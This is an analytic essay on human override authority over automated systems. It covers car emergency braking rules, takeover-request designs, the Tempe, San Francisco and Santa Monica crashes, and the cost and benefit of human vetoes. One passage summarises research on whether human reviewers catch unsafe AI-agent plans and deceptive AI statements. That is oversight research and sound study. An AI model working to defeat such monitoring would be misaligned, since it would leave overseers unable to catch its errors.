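A more sensitive system protects pedestrians better only while drivers leave it on. Suppose one system could prevent 60 per cent of pedestrian crashes but brakes unnecessarily so often that 30 per cent of drivers switch it off. Another could prevent only 50 per cent, but just 5 per cent of drivers switch it off. If the drivers are otherwise alike, the first system prevents 42 per cent of the crashes and the second prevents 47.5 per cent.

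R152 lets a manufacturer provide an off switch for emergency braking, but the driver must take at least two deliberate actions to use it, and the system must come back on at the next start. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) lists a proposal to extend the two-action requirement to cars in which switching off electronic stability control also switches off emergency braking.

FMVSS 127 forbids a general off switch for automatic emergency braking. Manufacturers may provide one for police vehicles, and may let the system switch off in tow mode, in low-range four-wheel drive, or when another system would interfere with it. The ban gives pedestrians more protection from impatient drivers. But it also means that drivers can't turn the system off if their car keeps braking for no reason, so a low rate of false braking becomes more important. The standard also requires the car to detect its own malfunctions,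 including a blocked sensor, and tell the driver about them.

Interrupting automatic braking during an emergency is different from switching the system off in advance. R152 requires that the driver be able to interrupt the braking through a positive action that shows awareness of the situation, such as pressing the accelerator hard or using the indicator. The driver therefore keeps final authority and can cut short false braking.

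Pressing the accelerator is not reliable evidence that the driver is aware of a pedestrian, because he may have meant to press the brake. The override would then cancel the pedestrian's protection, and the car would speed up towards the person it had detected. The UN regulation on pedal error covers some of these cases. Germany's 2025 proposal also asked the working party to consider emergency braking together with pedal error. At the same session, France raised the wider problem in a paper on false activation and driver intervention, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 152*.

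FMVSS 127 includes no corresponding right to interrupt braking. In its tests, the driver releases the accelerator within half a second of the warning, so they do not cover a driver who keeps pressing it. Manufacturers therefore have to decide when pressing the accelerator should cancel braking. One option is to let a firm press cancel braking for a possible false target but not for a pedestrian whom several sensors have detected. That would protect the pedestrian if a panicking driver pressed the accelerator, but the driver could not cancel the braking in the rare case where all the sensors were wrong.

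### The delay to the American standard

FMVSS 127 was still not compulsory in late 2026. NHTSA issued it in May 2024, with a deadline of 1 September 2029 for most manufacturers, and estimated that it would save at least 360 lives a year, counting both pedestrians and people in cars. After carmakers objected, the agency amended it in November 2024. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) explains that the agency corrected an error in the test with a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstruction and clarified the warning signals, but denied the petitioners' other requests.

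According to the lawyers Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, called the November ruling "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers and do little for pedestrians. It challenged the standard in court in January 2025, but the court suspended the case the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule. The industry's main technical complaint concerned collisions with other cars. According to The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request*, the industry thought it unrealistic to require cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour (100 kilometres per hour). NHTSA also postponed adding pedestrian braking to its five-star safety ratings until model year 2027.

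On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to 1 September 2031. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts a final rule, and the public has 60 days after the proposal's publication to comment, although the agency's announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, reads as if the change were final. The agency cited preliminary tests of 2025 models, in which cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It also asked for data on false braking and the danger of unexpected stops.

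Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of insurers with consumer and health organisations, called the delay unnecessary in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). It pointed out that about 90 per cent of new cars already have some form of automatic emergency braking. But a car can have the system and still fail to detect a pedestrian in the dark, so this does not resolve NHTSA's doubt. NHTSA's test results do not show that a delay is the best response either. The standard is meant to correct poor performance in low light, and carmakers have less reason to correct it quickly if the deadline moves.

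NHTSA could treat the requirements separately, keeping the 2029 date for pedestrian braking at town speeds and allowing more time for the high-speed tests with other cars. In the stopping example, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour on a dry road has 0.6 seconds to spare if its system detects the pedestrian at 25 metres. Data on false braking would help to establish whether production cars can do that reliably at night without also braking for people who are about to stop at the kerb.

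## Cars that drive themselves: takeover requests and driverless operation

Emergency braking helps a person who is driving, whereas a self-driving car does the driving itself and any person aboard is the backup. When the car cannot continue, someone has to take control, and designers must decide whether the person aboard may decline to do so.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into five levels. These differ from Sheridan's ten levels, which describe a single action rather than a whole way of driving. The table shows how the 2016 edition of the SAE standard, which Inagaki (2017) examines in *Automated Driving*, divides authority. The table omits SAE level 1, at which the driver still either steers or controls the speed.

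| SAE level | Who watches the road | Who takes over after a failure | Who may refuse a change of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | Driver | Driver, at any moment | Nobody |
| 3, conditional automation | System | Person aboard, on request | Nobody |
| 4, high automation | System, on certain roads or in certain conditions | System | The person may ignore a request, and the system may delay giving up control |
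| 5, full automation | System, everywhere | System | As at level 4 |

At SAE level 2, the driver supervises the system, which must disengage as soon as the driver asks (Inagaki, 2016). Inagaki thinks people are badly suited to this work because a reliable system seldom fails, which makes monitoring it boring. When it does fail, the driver has to act at once on incomplete information. In one of his examples, a lane-keeping system lost the road markings at an intersection and the car entered the oncoming lane.

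At SAE level 3, the driver does not have to watch the road but must respond to any takeover request. At level 4, the driver is not expected to respond, so the car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. This is a stable state, usually a stop, that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot continue.

### Five ways to request a takeover

A takeover request is a signal for the person aboard to resume driving. Inagaki used Sheridan's scale to design four versions of the request and compared them with the SAE standard's basic model, which he gave a fixed ten-second limit.

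| Design | What the car tells the person | What happens if he does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Take over within ten seconds | The system disengages after ten seconds, and nobody controls the car |
| Level 5 | Take over; the system will disengage once you have | The system keeps control and brings the car to a minimal risk condition |
| Level 6 | Take over within ten seconds, or refuse | The system disengages after ten seconds, and nobody controls the car |
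| Level 6.5 | Take over at once; the system is about to disengage | The system disengages immediately, and nobody controls the car |
| Level 7 | Take over at once; the system has just disengaged | Nobody has controlled the car since before the message |

At level 6, an explicit refusal has a different result from silence. If the person refuses, the system keeps control and brings the car to a minimal risk condition.

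Inagaki ranked level 5 as the least risky design, followed by level 6, the fixed limit and level 6.5. In 2018 he and Sheridan derived this order from a model of expected benefit. Let *a* be the benefit when the driver takes over successfully, *b* the benefit when the car brings itself to a minimal risk condition, and *c* the cost when nobody is in control. Let *r* be the probability that the driver takes over and *v* the probability that he refuses when he is allowed to. The expected values are then:

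- Fixed limit: *ra* − (1 − *r*)*c*
- Level 5: *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*
- Level 6: *ra* + *vb* − (1 − *r* − *v*)*c*

The first term is the same in all three, because the driver gets the same information and time. Level 5 is better than level 6 by (1 − *r* − *v*)(*b* + *c*), which is the probability of silence multiplied by the difference between a controlled stop and an uncontrolled car. Level 6 is better than the fixed limit by *v*(*b* + *c*). Level 6.5 is worse than the fixed limit because fewer drivers can take over immediately, and those who do will probably drive less well. Level 7 cannot be better than level 6.5, since it gives the driver even less warning.

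Suppose that, of 1,000 drivers asked to take over, 900 do so within ten seconds, 60 would refuse if they could, and 40 do not respond. Suppose also that only 600 manage to take over when the system is about to disengage.

| Design | Driver in control | Car stops itself | Nobody in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 5 | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Level 6 | 900 | 60 | 40 |
| Fixed limit | 900 | 0 | 100 |
| Level 6.5 | 600 | 0 | 400 |

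A veto improves safety because of the 60 drivers who refuse. A driver who feels ill, or who looks up and cannot make sense of the traffic, knows that he should not take over. Under the fixed limit he cannot signal this to the car, so it treats him like a driver who is about to take the wheel. The human-centred rule protects a person's power to command the machine, but in this case it is safer to protect his right to decline command.

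At level 5, silence already has the effect of a refusal, but a driver who refused at once would let the car start its own fallback sooner. Inagaki points out that a car might otherwise go ten seconds without effective control before the fallback starts, and he asks whether that is safe enough.

The ordering holds as long as a controlled stop is better than an uncontrolled car, which is hard to dispute. It also assumes that drivers respond equally often to the first three designs, which is less certain because people who know that the car will stop by itself may not bother to respond. With scores of 1 for a successful takeover, 0.5 for an automatic stop and −10 for an uncontrolled car, level 5 is better than the fixed limit when 90 per cent of drivers respond to the fixed limit, even if nobody responds to level 5. If 99 per cent respond to the fixed limit, level 5 is better only if more than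 78 per cent respond to level 5.

Inagaki and Sheridan also considered a car that starts to slow down while issuing the request. Slowing gives the driver more time and may alert him, so it helps with the fixed limit and with level 6. At level 5 it helps only if drivers handle the emergency better than the car does, because it leads more of them to take over from a machine that would otherwise have stopped the car. They set aside the further advantage that any crash would happen at a lower speed.

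### The dispute over SAE level 3

In the 2016 standard, an SAE level 3 system disengages "an appropriate time" after it requests a takeover. Inagaki and Sheridan concluded that this design was not a sensible target for development, because their model contains better ones. The best, the level 5 request, falls between SAE level 3, where the person is the fallback, and SAE level 4, where the system does not rely on anyone responding. They argued that the standard was missing a level, and proposed either restoring the "high automation" of SAE's 2014 edition, which worked this way, or letting SAE level 3 cars perform the fallback when the driver does not respond.

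One can reply that no level is missing. A car that can always reach a minimal risk condition without help has the defining ability of SAE level 4, even if it asks the driver to take over first. SAE's 2021 edition also clarifies that a level 3 car may stop itself in some circumstances, such as when there is a clear hard shoulder, as long as it is not guaranteed to do so in all of them.

This answers the objection to the classification but not the objection to the design. SAE's levels define terms and do not require manufacturers to choose the safest takeover request. A car that simply disengages after ten seconds can still meet the definition of SAE level 3, so any prohibition has to come from regulators.

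### How long drivers take

Whether ten seconds is enough depends on how quickly people can take over. De Winter and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Zhang and colleagues of 129 experiments, in which drivers took over in a little under three seconds on average. They took longer when holding a phone or looking at a screen, and less time when the situation was urgent.

An average takeover time doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they matter most for Inagaki's ordering. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Some drivers would therefore miss a ten-second limit, at least when nothing seemed urgent. In ten seconds, a car travels 167 metres at 60 kilometres per hour and 333 metres at 120.

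Drivers can also drive poorly after they have taken back the wheel. In a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after a handover. Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' notice of an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted sooner but drove worse, so a short takeover time can be a sign of haste rather than readiness. Most of these results come from simulators, where drivers expect something to happen and usually have not spent hours with a system that never required them to take over.

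Professional training does not remove the problem. In June 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, suddenly in control at 35,000 feet, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people aboard died. Inagaki and Sheridan cite the accident as a warning for cars.

### What UN R157 requires

UN Regulation 157 (R157) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car within its lane at SAE level 3. It came into force in 2021 with a speed limit of 60 kilometres per hour, and a later version allows up to 130. Drivers may use such a system only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier separating opposing traffic.

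The regulation matches Inagaki and Sheridan's side of the dispute over what a system should do when the driver does not respond. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a request and keeps driving. It must make the request more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still has not taken over, the system starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request, but it can start at once after a severe failure. The system switches on the hazard lights and slows the car to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

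The car also has to check that the driver is available, for example from his eye movements or his use of the controls. If he seems unavailable, it warns him, and if he does not react within 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. He can take over at any time by steering or braking, but the system may reduce or suppress the effect of his input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. This is a form of hard protection, so even the driver, who is supposed to be the fallback, does not always have final authority.

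At 130 kilometres per hour, the car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while it brakes. A minimal risk condition is only the least bad state the car can reach, and it may mean stopping in a motorway lane. Other vehicles can hit the car there, and its occupants may be tempted to get out onto a road designed to have no pedestrians.

### Tempe: a machine that waited for its human

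On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Volvo that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel and was supposed to be ready to take over. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

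The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 miles per hour (71 kilometres per hour). It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it lost the tracking history it needed to predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

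The system detected the imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. It then waited one second, as Uber had programmed it to do, to prevent false braking and give the operator time to act. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently, because its designers had reserved hard braking for collisions it could prevent entirely. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared as soon as it detected the danger, with no delay in the brakes, the impact speed would have been about 16 miles per hour.

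Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's automated system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash and found that this braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The operator had been watching a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for failing to assess the risks, supervise its operators or guard against their complacency, and attributed these failures to the company's poor safety culture. Uber had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

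In principle, this design respected human authority, because the system did not intervene so that the operator could decide. But the alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for even an attentive operator to act on it. Her distraction mattered because she might otherwise have seen Herzberg several seconds earlier, but a system that depends on its operator watching the road needs a way to check that she is.

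### San Francisco: a machine with no human aboard

On 2 October 2023 a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. It wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over and reach a minimal risk condition, so it drove towards the kerb with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to about 7 miles per hour, before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

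Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to examine the crash, concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised something had happened and would not have driven on without checking. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later that month, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles accused the company of not disclosing the dragging at first. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision.

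The Tempe car did too little because its designers relied on a human, whereas the San Francisco car pulled over when it should have stayed still, with no human there to stop it. The San Francisco failure is an example of the unforeseen situations that worry defenders of human authority. Pulling over is usually right after a minor collision, and the car had no information that this case was an exception. A person in the driving seat could have kept the car still, but so could a rule that the car must not move after hitting anyone until a human has confirmed that it is safe. Under such a rule, the machine would still handle emergency braking, and a human would decide whether the car can move again, because there is time for a human to make that decision.

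### Pedestrian injuries and driverless cars

Two accidents cannot show whether driverless cars are more or less dangerous to pedestrians than human drivers. The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, a self-driving company owned by Alphabet, whose cars operate at SAE level 4. In June 2026 it published results for more than 220 million driverless miles (about 355 million kilometres) in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, up to the end of March (Waymo, 2026).

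Waymo counted six crashes in which a pedestrian was injured, 93 per cent fewer than the 81 it would have expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. The figures cover surface streets, not freeways, and include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

Six crashes are too few for a precise estimate. If the benchmark is treated as exact, the 95 per cent Poisson interval runs from 2.2 to 13.1 crashes, which corresponds to a reduction of between 84 and 97 per cent. Even at the top of that range, the benchmark would have to be about six times too high for the difference to disappear. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues found a 92 per cent reduction in an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, so the result has held up as the distance nearly quadrupled.

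Errors in the benchmark are a bigger concern than chance. Waymo starts with police records of human crashes in the counties where it operates, then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. If police recorded every crash that injured a pedestrian, the expected number of these crashes would fall from 81 to about 55, and the reduction from 93 to 89 per cent. The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026) describes two newer Waymo studies that address time and location.

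Waymo employees did most of this work, using crash reports that the company must by law send to NHTSA. They publish the data so that others can repeat the calculation. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re separately compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Bodily injury claims were 92 per cent lower for Waymo's cars than for human-driven cars in general, and 90 per cent lower than for recent models. Better safety equipment in newer cars therefore explains little of the gap.

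These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians than the present mix of human drivers, which includes drunk, tired and distracted ones. They do not show that the cars are better than a careful driver. They also do not cover deaths separately, because Waymo considers even this distance too short for a statistically reliable comparison. The results apply only to one company's cars in five warm or mild metropolitan areas. Remote staff occasionally helped the cars, so the results reflect the combined performance of humans and machines.

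### The child in Santa Monica

One collision has tested how a driverless car compares with a careful driver. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between that car and the large Chevrolet in front of it. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 miles per hour (27 kilometres per hour). She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

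Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge, and braked to under 6 miles per hour before it hit her. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reports the company's claim that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour.

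The claim about reaction is plausible. If both braked at 8 metres per second squared, the figures imply that the human's brakes would have taken effect only about a quarter of a second after the car's. That assumes a quick driver, and many would react more slowly and hit the child before braking.

But the human driver in the model is also travelling at 17 miles per hour, and a careful driver might have slowed down before the child appeared. A car that brakes from 17 to 6 miles per hour over a given distance could, with the same braking, stop completely in that distance from √(17² − 6²), or about 15.9 miles per hour. By Waymo's figures, then, its car would not have hit the girl if it had been going at 15 when she stepped out at the same distance. An attentive human, who reacts more slowly, would have needed to be driving at roughly 12 or 13 to avoid her.

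The car was well within the speed limit of 25 miles per hour where the collision happened, but the NTSB places the spot only about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a zone with a limit of 15. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency is asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" in those surroundings, which is a separate question from how quickly it braked.

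Neither document confirms Waymo's account of the impact speed or its claim about a human driver. The NTSB's preliminary report gives no impact speed or probable cause. Waymo has since built a new model, which it describes as a benchmark for how "a careful and competent human driver" responds to conflicts. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) points out that the 14 mph figure came from the previous model. To answer NHTSA's question, a benchmark would have to include how such a driver approaches a school at drop-off time, as well as how the driver reacts once a child is in the road.

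### What remote staff may decide

After the collision in Santa Monica, a Waymo agent in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The car had stayed in its lane until then, unlike the Cruise car in San Francisco. The agent was providing remote assistance, which means giving a driverless car information or advice from a distance, without steering or braking. The agent could not have prevented the collision, because it unfolded in about a second.

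Remote staff have more power when a car has stopped and its software cannot determine whether to proceed. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

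The car's action was safe, but a human overrode it, probably with a poorer view than a driver in the car would have had. Waymo could instead have required approval from both the automated system and the agent before the car moved past a suspected school bus, so that either could keep it stopped. This is the same principle as letting either the driver or the system brake for a pedestrian, and it suits decisions that can wait.

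The drawback is that more cars would be left standing. Thubron's *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* reports that groups of Waymo cars stood still at intersections during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. The cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but Waymo explained that they sometimes sent staff a request for confirmation, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers were late. A human check that works for one car can fail when a whole fleet needs it, and stationary cars can block ambulances and force pedestrians to walk around them.

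The agent's wrong answer explains only one of many such incidents. Waymo issued a recall for this fault in December 2025, but most of the violations came after the company said it had updated its cars, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The Austin school district recorded 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then moved on while a pupil was crossing. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

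The injury statistics do not count these incidents because no child was hit, but a car that repeatedly passes school buses may have avoided hitting one only by luck. The safety engineer Philip Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the school district asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours and that the company refused. Pedestrians and those who act for them could not order the fleet off the road, although the company could have withdrawn it at any time.

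### Rules for driverless cars

R157 assumes that a driver is available, so it does not cover a car with nobody at the wheel. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general and sent it to its parent body for a vote in June. The draft would require a manufacturer to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that its system is free of unreasonable risk. The manufacturer would also have to monitor its cars once they are on the road. The draft's benchmark for a system is a competent and careful human driver, the standard that is in dispute in Santa Monica.

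The United States has no federal approval process for driverless systems. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the ordinary safety standards, but none of those standards specifies how well an automated system must drive. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes, and it can investigate defects and order recalls. It therefore acts mostly after something has gone wrong, as it did with the school buses.

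States decide whether driverless cars may operate on their roads. California requires a permit, a communication link with a remote operator, and a vehicle that can reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Since July 2026, police there have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Emergency services can order a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must relay the order to its fleet within two minutes.

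## What a human veto adds, and who answers for the outcome

Supporters of the human-centred rule give two reasons for it. The first is that a system makes better decisions when a person can overrule the machine. The second is that a person with the final say must answer for the outcome. These reasons need separate tests, because a supervisor who approves everything does not improve decisions but can still be held responsible in court.

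### The arithmetic of a veto

Suppose that a machine chooses between two options, such as waiting and moving off, and is right 95 per cent of the time. A supervisor with a veto corrects 40 per cent of its errors but also overturns 5 per cent of its correct decisions. Together, their accuracy is:

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.9225

In every 10,000 decisions, the supervisor corrects 200 errors and creates 475 new ones, so accuracy falls from 95 per cent to 92.25. The veto improves accuracy only if:

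(share of decisions that are correct) × (share of these overturned) < (share that are errors) × (share of these corrected)

Here the supervisor would have to overturn fewer than about 2.1 per cent of the machine's correct decisions. The table shows how this limit changes if the supervisor always corrects 40 per cent of errors.

| Accuracy of the machine alone | Accuracy if the supervisor overturns 5 per cent of correct decisions | Share the supervisor can overturn before accuracy falls |
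|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84% | 10% |
| 90% | 89.5% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 92.25% | 2.1% |
| 99% | 94.45% | 0.4% |

The same supervisor improves the results of a poor machine but worsens those of a good one, because a better machine makes fewer errors to fix and more right decisions that the supervisor can wrongly overrule. Real supervisors may do even worse with a very accurate machine, since people who rarely see errors tend to stop looking for them.

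This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If missing one of the machine's errors did ten times as much harm as overturning a correct decision, the supervisor in the example could overturn up to 21 per cent of correct decisions before the veto did more harm than good. When a veto can only make the machine wait, using it wrongly often does less harm than missing an error. Wrongly keeping a driverless car behind a school bus causes a delay, but wrongly ordering it past the bus could kill a child.

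### Experiments with people and AI

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, which is much like having a veto.

The results are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in units of their standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, letting them decide led to worse results than the AI got alone (g = −0.54).

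In one of the pooled studies, an AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. People alone scored 55 per cent on the reviews and 69 per cent with the AI's help, which was less than the AI scored alone. On the birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with help, more than either scored alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

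Newer AI has not changed the average result. In their second analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, published in October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) drew on 420 papers about experiments with generative AI. They again found that people with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the second figure rests on far less data. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work.

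These averages come mostly from studies that gave people little chance to learn when to use a veto. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback afterwards on which decisions had been right. Human–AI combinations tended to do better than the better of the two alone when people received this feedback (g = 0.12) and worse when they did not (g = −0.17), but neither figure was clearly different from zero. No study had varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

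Practice may therefore help people use a veto better, but many supervisors never get clear feedback. A judge who detains a defendant before trial, for example, cannot find out what that person would have done if released.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Bail decisions also provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in an American city who received an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant and could overrule it. The researchers compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. They used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

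The judges' overrides raised the rate of pretrial misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges would have done better by overriding at random, but 10 per cent did better than the algorithm.

Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar in the data. The successful judges seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, calls this explanation only suggestive because the study covered just 62 judges.

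The judges had more time than a driver or pilot has in an emergency, so time alone does not make a veto useful. Seniority is also not a reliable guide to who should have a veto, since the judges whose overrides worked well had no more years of experience than the rest. A court could give those judges more discretion, but it would first have to measure the results of overrides.

### When a veto helps

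A supervisor can correct a machine only if the two make different mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They asked 416 people to judge 3,957 items, including plans by AI agents that might be unsafe and statements that might be deceptive. Three people voted on each item, and the researchers compared the result with the answer from Sonnet, an AI model.

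The people were right and the model wrong on 12.7 per cent of items, while the reverse was true on 15.5 per cent. Always using the people's answer would therefore have lowered accuracy from the model's 65.3 per cent to 62.5 per cent. Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to 78 per cent, but it was hard to know when to use the people's answer. Shi and colleagues tested selection rules for each combination, and even the best rule scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

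They had also chosen tasks that were difficult for the models. A machine that is right 95 per cent of the time leaves people at most 5 per cent of decisions to correct. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of items, and combining their judgements raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone.

Supervisors also become less independent once they have seen the machine's suggestions. When Shi and colleagues showed people three possible answers from the model, the share of items they got right among those the model got wrong fell from 36.7 per cent to 20.6. Their accuracy rose on items the model had answered correctly, so their overall score hardly changed, and a designer who looked only at that score would miss the problem. This is a good reason to have supervisors record their own judgement before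 they see the machine's, although the comparison does not prove that the suggestions caused the drop.

Showing people the evidence may be better than showing them the machine's conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that people checking facts relied too much on an AI assistant when it showed its explanation, confidence and verdict, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Choosing between human and AI ratings based on the AI's confidence was also more accurate than using either alone, so a good selection rule is possible for at least some tasks.

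A veto is also more useful in conditions that the machine handles badly. Suppose that the machine in the first example is right only half the time in heavy snow. The supervisor, with the same error rates, would raise accuracy from 50 to 67.5 per cent. It would make sense to let the supervisor overrule the machine only in heavy snow, but only if someone can recognise such conditions in advance. If no one can, the supervisor has to notice them during operation.

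People can sometimes catch an automated system's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) and an abstract reposted by Talking Machines describe a hotline for reports of child maltreatment, where a software fault sometimes gave staff the wrong risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They had other information about the family, so a faulty score could look wrong to them.

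A veto can also stop an error that a whole fleet repeats. Cars with the same software may all misread the same junction, whereas different drivers make different mistakes. If 1,000 cars pass the junction each day and all would misread it, a person who closes it to the fleet after ten errors prevents 990 more on the first day. That person does not have to react within a second or catch each error. A mistaken veto would also affect every car, so the company needs enough evidence before it issues one.

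### Blame without control

The second defence of the human-centred rule is Billings's argument from responsibility. But Inagaki and Sheridan point out that an operator with full authority can still be unable to use it, because even someone who understands the situation perfectly may have too little time to decide and act. When the time is too short for anyone, they argue, it may be unwise to blame the operator just because the designers gave that person all the authority.

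In 1985, David Woods described a problem that researchers call the authority–responsibility double bind. The machine in effect makes the decision, but the operator remains responsible for it. After an accident, critics can see whether the machine's advice was good, and they can fault the operator for following bad advice or rejecting good advice. The operator may have had no way to tell which it was when making the decision.

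To judge an operator fairly, investigators have to ask whether a competent person could have recognised the failure from the information displayed and taken control in time to recover. The crew in the first 737 MAX crash, for instance, had to deal with MCAS without having read about it in their manuals.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined how the public assigns blame after accidents with automated systems and found that people may hold an operator responsible for events the operator had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, according to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technological system.

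This can happen even when the operator is partly at fault. After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been distracted, so some blame was fair, but convicting her did not correct the design decisions that had made the car depend on her attention.

Fear of blame can also change how operators use a veto, so a rule meant to keep someone responsible can make decisions worse. If an employer punishes staff only for accidents that the machine causes, they may overrule it whenever they have the slightest doubt, and overturn too many correct decisions. If the employer punishes them only for accidents that follow an override, they may never overrule the machine, even when it is wrong.

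### Control without a last-second veto

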